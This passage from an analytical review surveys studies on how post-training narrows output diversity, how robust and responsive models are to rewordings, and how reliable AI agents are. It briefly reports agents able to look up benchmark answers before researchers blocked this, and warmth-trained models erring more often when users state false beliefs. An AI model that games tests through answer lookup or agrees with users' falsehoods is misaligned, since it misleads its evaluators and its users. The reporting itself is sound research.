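This reply works well for questions of fact and opinion, where one answer can list five candidates for the greatest woman in history. It works less well for fiction, because a writer can't use a ghost story that combines five openings. The study's open-ended questions also left out most writing and rewriting tasks. The study therefore doesn't contradict the poetry result, but it shows that measured diversity can fall while the user gets a better answer.

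Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated useful variety from mistakes more directly. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt from Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among all the answers and among only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained when they counted only correct programs, so nearly all of it came from the removal of faulty code. On mathematics 57–64% of the loss remained, and on a test of following formatting instructions 83% did, so on these tasks the model had mostly lost alternative correct answers.

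Stories have no correct answer to filter by. The base model's 16 stories had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, but this fell to around 2.6 after full post-training. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reader is therefore probably better off with the trained model for a single story, but will notice a formula after reading all 16. Counting distinct words and phrases would not have revealed this loss of variety, since one trained model's diversity on that measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 even as its plots converged.

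### Which part of the training narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much diversity each stage of training removed. The Think models learned to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models to answer directly. For the RL-Zero models, the developers skipped the usual stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

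| Model | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards is the stage most like agentic training, and it reduced creativity the least. This fits the theoretical expectation that rewarding every correct answer equally doesn't change their relative proportions. It is also evidence against the claim that training for dependability makes chatbots dull, since most of the loss came from the steps that turn a base model into an assistant.

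However, the RL-Zero models got only 50–61% of grade-school maths problems right on the first try, compared with 93% for the final Think model, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Reinforcement learning can also sharply reduce a model's diversity on particular tasks. On the same maths problems, it lowered the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, as the reward concentrated probability on one dominant method. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for working code kept 88% of the base model's diversity, while the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. A model trained as a coding agent might therefore lose more diversity than the average.

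The instruction examples seem to matter more than the training method. The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much diversity at that stage. The developers then built the Instruct model from the Think model, using examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Some of those examples showed how to call software tools. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants one model that can both use tools and produce varied output, though tool calls were only part of the mixture.

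*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stories became less varied as it fitted its instruction examples more closely, and that adding more examples made this worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on examples can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data, and can bring it closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. If so, narrow examples cause the loss of diversity at this stage, and developers could collect better ones.

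Another proposed cause is that raters prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* found this preference among equally correct answers, with an estimated strength of 0.57 when one base model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 when another was, both clearly above zero. But typical text may also be clearer or better organised, which a correctness score wouldn't capture, so the raters may not have been rewarding familiarity itself. Raters' preferences also can't easily explain a loss that occurs before preference training, as most of the Think model's loss did.

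Preference training still adds to the problem in some models. In the single-number test by West and Potts, the version of Llama 3.1 with only instruction tuning was the least biased of the aligned models and usually the best of them in the games. In Olmo's Think model, by contrast, instruction tuning caused nearly all the damage. Karouzos and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for such differences: a model already narrowed by one stage has little left to lose at the next.

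The narrowing also tends to happen early in an answer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) estimated how many plausible continuations a model has at each point in its text. Base models start with many and gradually narrow as they write, whereas aligned models start with far fewer. In a small agentic test, unexpected feedback from the environment widened the range again. An agent that gets a surprising error from a tool may therefore have more options than its first few words suggest.

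### Recovering variety by asking for it

Users can recover some of the lost variety by asking differently. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently, and took ten answers to each from 20 aligned models. They counted two answers as distinct only if someone who had seen one would gain from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names didn't count. A trained classifier applied this test and agreed with human labels 79% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76.

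They then tried several prompting methods on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Telling the model to give unique answers or rewording the prompt helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer while the earlier ones were still in the conversation, as a ghost story writer might after rejecting an opening, worked much better. It brought all three models roughly level with eight people who had each answered the same questions.

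Asking a model for several answers at once with their probabilities, as in *Verbalized Sampling*, raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Including the probabilities helped more for stories than for jokes. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with an ordinary request, 58.8 with a request for five jokes and 62.5 with probabilities. For stories, it was 22.2 with an ordinary request, 29.6 with a list and 34.7 with probabilities. People who compared pairs of outputs also found more variety with this method, though their average rating for poems only rose from 1.90 to 2.39 on a four-point scale.

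Larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from this method as their smaller counterparts. The basic version somewhat reduced quality, especially in the smaller models, but a version that has the model think first improved quality in the larger ones. The method also worked after every stage of post-training, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

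Other prompting methods are more specialised. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) has a model accept or reject proposed coin flips so that the accepted ones match the intended odds. This cut Llama 3.1 70B's average error from 19.8 to 6.1. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in different human languages raises the limit on how varied its answers can be. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Think models, accuracy on hard tasks fell and diversity stayed low, apart from a small gain on stories.

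### Mixing two models, or changing the training

Wang and colleagues built BACo, which combines a base model and its aligned version word by word and gets its variety from the base model. In the most successful version, the program first checks what the aligned model would write next. If that is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it. Otherwise, the program checks the probability of the base model's most likely next word. If that probability is below a set threshold, many continuations are plausible and the base model writes the next word; if it is above the threshold, the aligned model does.

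After "Once upon a", for example, nearly all the probability is on "time", so the aligned model would write that word. Dozens of words could follow "Behind the door she found a", so the base model would choose the next one. Raising the threshold means the base model writes more of the text. In practice, the base model contributes most near the beginning, where a story's characters and setting are still undecided.

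The mixture of base and aligned models did well on measures of meaning. Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality for many methods and settings, and identified the results that no other method beat on both. The mixture produced 40.5% of these, compared with 29.2% for the aligned model alone at various temperatures. Mixing two aligned models achieved almost nothing, which suggests that the base model was the source of the variety.

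Four expert judges found the mixture's answers more creative than the aligned model's on 80% of the NoveltyBench prompts and 62% of the prompts from real chats. On NoveltyBench, they also rated the quality of the mixture's answers higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83. These results may overstate the mixture's advantage, because the aligned answers the judges saw had an average automatic quality score of 5.93, well below the 7.62 from the preliminary test.

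Wang and colleagues also tried a 70-billion-parameter model on Artificial Hivemind, a 2025 test by Jiang and colleagues that measures how much models repeat themselves in open-ended chat. At matched quality, 15% of the mixture's output counted as clearly diverse, compared with 8% for the better of two ordinary sampling methods, but most of the mixture's output was still repetitive.

Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including DivPO, which selects training examples to keep answers that are good but rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Springer and colleagues instead add short notes on topic, genre and so on to the documents used to train the base model. The model learns to write a note first and then a text that fits it. During post-training, the developer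 trains only how the model writes the text, so its choice of topics stays as broad as before. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap with its base model. This method is expensive because it requires training a new base model.

Several of these fixes leave developers with a single model, which weakens the case for separate chatbots and agents.

### Whether chatbot users notice or mind

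*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that help from generative AI could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to each other. Karouzos and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Anderson and colleagues, in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct from each other.

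The poetry judges' preference for pleasant poems is also some reason to doubt that users would complain. Yet those judges had no project of their own, and a novelist who works with a model for months may care much more about originality. Wang and colleagues' judges could tell the difference when they saw sets of answers side by side, but chatbot users normally see one answer at a time.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues leave open how much diversity users want. Everyone expects a dice roll to vary, but someone who asks which car to buy may reasonably want the same advice each time. To estimate usefulness, they assumed that after each answer a user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and that an answer equivalent to an earlier one has no value. Llama 3.2 1B gave more distinct answers than any other model, 6.74 out of ten, but under these assumptions it was less useful than Llama 3.1 405B,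 which gave 3.20. They call for studies of how users actually behave.

None of these experiments followed ordinary chatbot users over time to see whether they noticed repetition, worked around it or left for another product. The evidence that alignment reduces diversity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that users lose something they value. The argument for separate models depends on both claims.

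### What small open models can show about frontier ones

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, because comparing a base model with its aligned version requires access to both, and companies rarely release the base versions of their best models. A result from Llama 2 7B can show that a kind of training can narrow a model's answers, but not how large the effect is in a much bigger model with different training.

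Alignment training may reduce variety more in larger models. Springer and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of eight models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, on stories that began "Once upon a time". Stories became more varied with size among the base models, but usually less varied among the aligned ones. The researchers suggest that larger models fit the narrow post-training examples more closely. If the trend continues, experiments on small models will underestimate how much variety larger models lose.

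Larger models don't always give less varied answers. On NoveltyBench, the number of distinct answers from Google's Gemma 2 fell from 5.66 to 3.25 to 3.03 as the model grew, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion one (3.20 versus 2.49). Larger models also gained more from Verbalized Sampling, so they may retain more variety than their default answers show.

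The commercial models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Developers may have since changed their training examples, their rewards and the balance between chat and agentic training. In Olmo 3, changing the examples shifted much of the loss from one stage of training to another, even though the model's size and the order of the stages stayed the same.

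## Experiments on rewording prompts and responsiveness to the user

A chatbot can give varied answers and still ignore what its user asks for, so the argument for separate models needs evidence about responsiveness as well as creativity. In particular, training for prompt robustness might make a model less useful to people who choose their words carefully.

### Which changes of wording matter in creative work

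Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts, ran each one 100 times on every model, and had a program score the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model 41%, and chance differences between runs 11%. The other 12% arose because some models responded more strongly than others to particular prompts.

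| Prompt | Average originality | Average number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 3.49 | 58 |
| Same request with typing errors | 3.48 | 56 |
| Extra formatting rule | 3.51 | 46 |
| Information reordered | 3.59 | 55 |
| Light rewording | 3.63 | 63 |
| One example included | 3.48 | 50 |
| Told to think step by step | 3.46 | 61 |
| Told to avoid generic ideas | 3.81 | 24 |
| Told to be bold and draw on many fields | 3.88 | 55 |
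| Told it is the most creative person on the planet | 3.89 | 20 |

Most of the prompts' influence came from the last three, which asked for something different. Typing errors moved no model's average by more than 0.05. The variance among the averages for the plain request and its four minor variants is only about a seventh of the variance across all ten prompts. That fraction probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the light rewording also asked for ideas that "go beyond typical uses".

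So prompt sensitivity is valuable in creative work mainly when the user asks for something new. A writer who wants stranger ideas can get them by asking, and would lose almost nothing if the model ignored typing errors. The danger is that a developer might misjudge which prompts mean the same thing. The plain request already asked for "original and creative ideas", so a careless developer might treat the instruction to be bold as a paraphrase of it and train the model to respond identically to both. This would remove a difference that users want.

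Some sensitivity to prompt wording is unwanted even in creative work. The formatting rule, which banned titles and colons, cut the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points even though it had nothing to do with bottles.

The prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, compared with 51% for the model and 34% for chance. Haase and colleagues' conclusion that their prompts had little effect on quantity seems too strong, because telling a model that it was the most creative person on the planet shortened the average list in all 12 models. The percentage is small because the models differ so much, with GPT 5.2 averaging 158 ideas and Mistral Nemo 11. Shorter lists may have raised the originality scores by leaving out weaker ideas, though the prompt to be bold produced scores almost as high with lists of nearly normal length.

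Models also differed in how much they gained from a better prompt. The creative persona raised Grok 4.1's score from 3.52 to 4.39, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 3.39 to 3.51. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.03 on the plain request, higher than Llama's score with any prompt, so a model can be original without relying much on the prompt's wording. These results come from one household object and an automatic scorer that tended to rate longer ideas higher, although Gemini still ranked first after a correction for length.

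### Reaching an output and hitting the one requested

A model that changes its output when the user asks may still not make the change the user wanted. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two abilities with control theory, the mathematics engineers use to design thermostats and autopilots. It treats a conversation as a system that the user steers. Each user message is an input, the model's reply is the system's new state, and a program measures a feature of the reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1.

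An output is reachable from a given opening if some series of messages leads to it. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every opening, though the researchers relax this to at least 90% of openings. They call a model calibrated if its output matches the request. For example, a lift that can reach every floor but never goes to the one you select has perfect reachability and poor calibration. A chatbot needs both to be responsive to its user.

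The researchers can't try every message, so they divide the scale into N bins and sample. If a reply has a probability of at least p of landing in some bin, the chance of missing that bin in m tries is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, they need

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

tries. With ten bins, and both p and δ at 5%, that comes to 104. The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works, but its guarantee covers only the kinds of message the researchers sampled.

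In the main experiment, three small assistants had to write a story with a given level of formality. After each attempt, an automatic message reported the score and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. *Controllable AI* (2026), reviewing the result, notes that Google's Gemma3-4B was controllable over barely half the scale. With five examples, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B could reach the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

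In one successful conversation, Qwen was asked for a formality of about 26%. It first wrote a complaint about being tired of the weather, which scored 12%, and after feedback wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25%. When asked for 96%, it kept scoring above 99%. Its successive attempts told the reader to proceed to the designated location "at once", "immediately", "without delay", and then "at once" again.

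Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Gemma could reach every level of formality, but couldn't reach both odd and even numbers from enough openings to count as controllable. Qwen managed odd and even numbers perfectly, but when the researchers asked for sentences with a particular average word length, it covered 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma. Qwen often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

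The same team tested image generators, and two of them showed most clearly why reachability isn't enough. They would have scored well on a measure of output diversity because they produced images at every level of colour saturation, but the saturation of their images had almost no correlation (below 0.1) with the level requested.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models had a wider controllable range of formality, though calibration improved mostly among the smallest ones. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random outputs. Few users would ask for a story that is 26% formal, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. But nobody had trained these models to ignore rewordings, so such training isn't needed to explain poor responsiveness in a chatbot.

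### What happened as chatbots improved

The history of chatbots offers a rough test of whether robustness and responsiveness trade off. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compares 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The researchers gave the models addition problems, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They asked each question in 15 natural wordings and classified the replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant (giving no real answer).

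Larger models and those with instruction tuning or human feedback gave more correct answers. They were also more consistent across wordings: if they got a question right or wrong in one wording, they were more likely to do the same in another. So post-training made models both easier to instruct and less sensitive to wording, which is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between the two. However, the tasks had right answers, and the study didn't test whether models adapted their tone or style.

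The reliability problem in the paper's title is mostly about avoidance. Early models often failed to answer, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The later models also kept failing some easy questions as they improved on hard ones, so there was no range of tasks on which users could safely trust them. In a separate test, people often accepted wrong answers as correct. But much of the early avoidance was text that didn't answer the question, rather than a sensible admission of ignorance, and base models had been safer partly because their failures were easier to spot.

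Later models only partly improved on these results. A follow-up document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues contains dozens of examples of the same problems in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Hand-picked examples can show that these problems persist, but not how common they are. *RoParQ* (2025), a test with paraphrased questions, found that robustness generally grows with model size. But in a study cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model varied slightly more across prompts than the 7-billion-parameter version, although its average score was higher.

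In the bottle experiment, models from late 2025 coped with typing errors almost perfectly, though this was only one task. Agents seem to need more work. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), small models lost 21–52% of their success rate on household tasks when the instructions were paraphrased, and those trained by reinforcement learning lost most of their advantage over larger untrained ones.

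### Making a chatbot warmer

Another way to look for a conflict is to improve something chatbot users like and see whether dependability falls. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, did this with warmth in five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. The final version appeared in Nature in April 2026.

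In one study, GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. Researchers trained language models on the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase (8.6 points) on the medical questions.

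The researchers also added personal remarks that had no bearing on the correct answer. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. This loss of prompt robustness is the closest any of these experiments comes to the conflict in the argument, because training made the models attend more to feelings, which then affected answers that should not have depended on them. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', even without any emotional remark.

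Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B on one test. Their replies were shorter, but the gap in error rates was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

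The results lend some support to separate models, since a company could make its chatbots warm without doing the same to its agents. But using a separate model to handle refunds would not help people who ask the warm chatbot medical questions. Instructing the original models to be warm generally caused smaller and less consistent losses than training them to be warm, so a single model that is warm only when told to be might avoid much of the damage.

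It is less clear whether the conflict is unavoidable. The training data contained only a few thousand replies, while companies can reward warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though they don't know whether this would preserve both qualities.

### Training for the same answer across rewordings

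Developers can also train models for prompt robustness. The simplest method is to show the model many wordings of each task. Other methods penalize the model when its answers to two wordings differ, or reward it when they agree. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses rewards to train models that look up documents before answering. Such a system often retrieved different documents when a question was reworded, but its average accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the inconsistency.

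*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several training methods on four base models with up to eight billion parameters. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with unfamiliar kinds of task. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched a reference answer. For Llama 3.2 1B, grouping the training examples so that each update used a single wording raised the score on the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36. More elaborate methods rarely did better, and with every method the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40–57% of performance.

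Putting every wording of a question into the same training update narrowed the gap in scores between wordings, but mostly by lowering the score on the best one. A developer who measured only consistency would have counted this as progress. Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute this to different wordings pushing the same parameters in opposite directions, which happened for 57–64% of parameters.

Sadrieh proposes a partial remedy in which training keeps, for each parameter, only the changes that agree with the majority direction, so conflicting wordings no longer cancel each other out. When training adjusted all of a model's parameters, this nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Most of that variation came from particular pairings of wording and question. A phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with the next, so a user can't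 solve the problem by learning one good way to ask.

The CoIN method comes closest to training for both robustness and responsiveness at once. It moves the model's internal representations of equivalent requests closer together, and those of requests that look alike but mean different things further apart. In the refund example, it would group the polite and rude messages about the kettle and separate a return after 25 days from one after 35. When Sadrieh and Štefánik tested it, CoIN clearly separated prompts paired with their answers, but the advantage almost disappeared when the model saw the prompt alone, so the model had not really learned which differences in a request mattered.

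These training studies mostly used questions with short, checkable answers, and Sadrieh and Štefánik list open-ended writing among the things they did not test. No published experiment seems to have directly tested the claim that robustness training harms responsiveness. Such a test would involve training a model to ignore rewordings, then measuring whether it still followed requests about style or whether people still liked using it.

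### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test could give three copies of one assistant the same amount of training. The first would train on refund cases and similar agentic tasks, each in a single wording. The second would train on the same tasks in many wordings, with a reward for reaching the same outcome every time. The third would be trained like the second, except that part of its training would use near-identical requests that need different outcomes, and writing tasks in which tone matters.

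The researchers would then measure success on reworded tasks and on near-identical ones, such as the two kettle returns. To measure responsiveness, they could reuse the formality test and the bottle prompts. Asking for the most creative person on the planet raised average originality by 0.40 in the bottle experiment, so if that gain fell to 0.10 after robustness training, the loss would be substantial. People with writing projects of their own should also use each copy for several weeks without knowing which one they have, because a formality score doesn't measure whether a model detected a gloomy mood.

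If the argument is right, the second copy will become more robust than the first but worse to write with. If the third copy matches the second on refunds and the first on writing, the harm comes from careless training, and one model can do both jobs. If it falls short on either, the researchers should repeat the test with larger models to see whether the trade-off shrinks.

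## Measurements of what agents need: reliability and invention

One premise of the argument for separate models is that unattended agents need consistency and prompt robustness. Another is that they can manage with less creativity than a chatbot. A group at Princeton University has tested agents for reliability and creativity, and its results support the first premise better than the second.

### How the Princeton group measured reliability

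Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They gave each model tools and ran it as an agent on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code and reading files, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The second set came from the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

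Each agent attempted every task five times. An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five results agree, 0.36 if the agent succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Suppose a refund agent attempts ten cases five times each. It gets seven cases right every time, two cases right four times, and one case right three times. Its success rate is 92%, but its outcome consistency is 0.78.

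A preprint of the study miscalculated this score. Its formula gave zero to every task on which the results differed at all, so agents looked much less consistent than they were. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results website, explains the error and lists corrected scores. The group also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that had copied the test, and blocked both.

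The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so an operator could not have removed the remaining inconsistency by lowering the temperature. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have no temperature setting, so their results may include ordinary random variation.

To measure prompt robustness, the group had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some were easier than the originals. One original question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one rewording named Paris, so the agent no longer had to identify the city.

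### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The table shows six of the models, with scores averaged over the two sets of tasks.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 53% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 47% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
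| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80% | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Success rates across all 15 models ranged from 17% to 80%. Their overall reliability scores, which combine consistency, robustness and how well the agents judged their own success, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They found moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

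This comparison depends partly on the scales, because some components of the overall score were already near their maximum in older models. Outcome consistency gives clearer evidence, at least for OpenAI's models. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 63% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for GPT-5.2, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Google's models improved more, from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash about a year later.

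Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their results vary more between attempts. If that is right, it is the study's closest parallel to the trade-off in the argument, because a wider range of approaches would help a novelist but could make a refund agent less predictable.

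Much of this pattern may be a result of arithmetic, though. An agent that fails at almost everything can't be very inconsistent. The weakest model on GAIA succeeded 13% of the time, and any agent with that success rate must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.55. For an agent that succeeds 63% of the time, the minimum is 0.07. The six highest consistency scores on GAIA belong to the four most accurate models and the two least accurate.

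Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids this problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google built for speed and low cost, had almost the same success rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly higher outcome consistency, but Pro varied less in the steps it took and the resources it used. Small differences mean little here because, with only 26 airline tasks, one task dropping from five successes to four lowers an agent's τ-bench consistency by 0.025.

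### Reworded requests, failed tools and misplaced confidence

Prompt robustness differed widely between models, with scores on GAIA from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, meaning its success rate fell from 47% to about 32% when the questions were reworded. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, a fall from 79% to about 70%. The model with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored only 0.77. Rabanser and colleagues describe the gains among the newest models as generally modest.

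Rewording did less damage on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.87 for the older OpenAI model, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports the maximum of 1.00 for the newer one. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on a completely different search. A general-purpose model can therefore already handle careless wording in this kind of routine customer service. This weakens the case for building a separate model, although the results cover only 26 tasks.

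Most agents' success rates also fell very little when the researchers injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. But this was a weak test of whether agents can recover from failure. In the published pseudocode, the surrounding software retries a failed call up to three times before reporting an error, so an error would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls.

An inconsistent agent is easier to use if it can tell which cases it got wrong, because a shop can send those to a person. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 rated the success higher in 72% of comparisons between a success and a failure, up from 57% for GPT-5.2. Chance would give 50%. On GAIA, the figure fell from 80% for GPT-5.2 to 76% for GPT-5.5. Because the ratings come after the task, a shop that relied on them would have to hold each refund until the agent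 had rated its work.

None of the 15 models was a dedicated agentic model, so the study can't show whether separate training would make agents more dependable. Among the models tested, the newer ones broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but consistency improved little. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the qualities that improved, but they can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods private. If they are right, consistency might improve once developers train for it, and nothing in the study implies that this would require a separate model.

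### Two objections to treating reliability separately

According to Rabanser and colleagues, greater capability ensures reliability only when an agent never fails, because such an agent is consistent by definition. Below that level, two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in consistency, and the one that always fails the same tasks is easier to work around. If models did become reliable simply by becoming more capable, there would be much less reason to build dedicated agentic models.

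The GAIA scores support the sceptic somewhat more than this answer suggests. The four most accurate models (69% to 79% success) all scored 0.83 or 0.84 for outcome consistency, well above the models of middling accuracy. But 0.84 is a poor score for unattended work. An agent would get it if, on a quarter of its tasks, one run in five had the opposite outcome from the rest.

The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say that users of their scores can leave out whatever doesn't suit the job. They add that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration that lets a model discover new strategies. This is close to the argument's second step, that training for dependability reduces creativity, but they offer it as a possibility and did not test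 it.

They also describe temperature as a dial between consistency and creativity, which is too simple because raising the temperature can't restore what training has removed. The conflict between the two is also narrower than their example suggests, because outcome consistency depends only on whether each attempt succeeds or fails. A tool that produced different good ideas every time would get a perfect score if the tester counted any good new idea as a success.

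### Automating work and assisting a person

How much reliability a system needs depends largely on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers could reject bad suggestions.

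The refund agent could work with or without supervision. If it drafts decisions for a clerk to approve, an occasional wrong draft takes up a minute of the clerk's time. If it pays customers overnight, the same mistake costs the shop money and may treat two customers in the same position differently. However, supervision takes work, as the AI researchers Owen interviewed pointed out.

This distinction doesn't match the one between chatbots and agents. A coding agent can take hundreds of actions and still leave the final decision to a programmer, while a chatbot that only answers questions can do harm without any human check. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The company refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer.

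So an airline could not choose a model for its help page by dividing models into chatbots and agents. The page is conversational, but it needs the dependability that, under this argument, only agents need. An agent that suggests plots to a novelist can be inconsistent with little harm, since the novelist will throw most of the suggestions away.

### Agents that attempted original research

The need for invention is clearest in research, where an agent has to find an answer that nobody has given it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The study's lead researchers include Rabanser and several others from the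 reliability study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

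The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But both papers were graded as clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures, two of which concern invention. The agents responded to setbacks without creativity, and they did not start again when an approach had failed. The agents' opening ideas were reasonable, and the human authors recognised some of their own early thinking in them.

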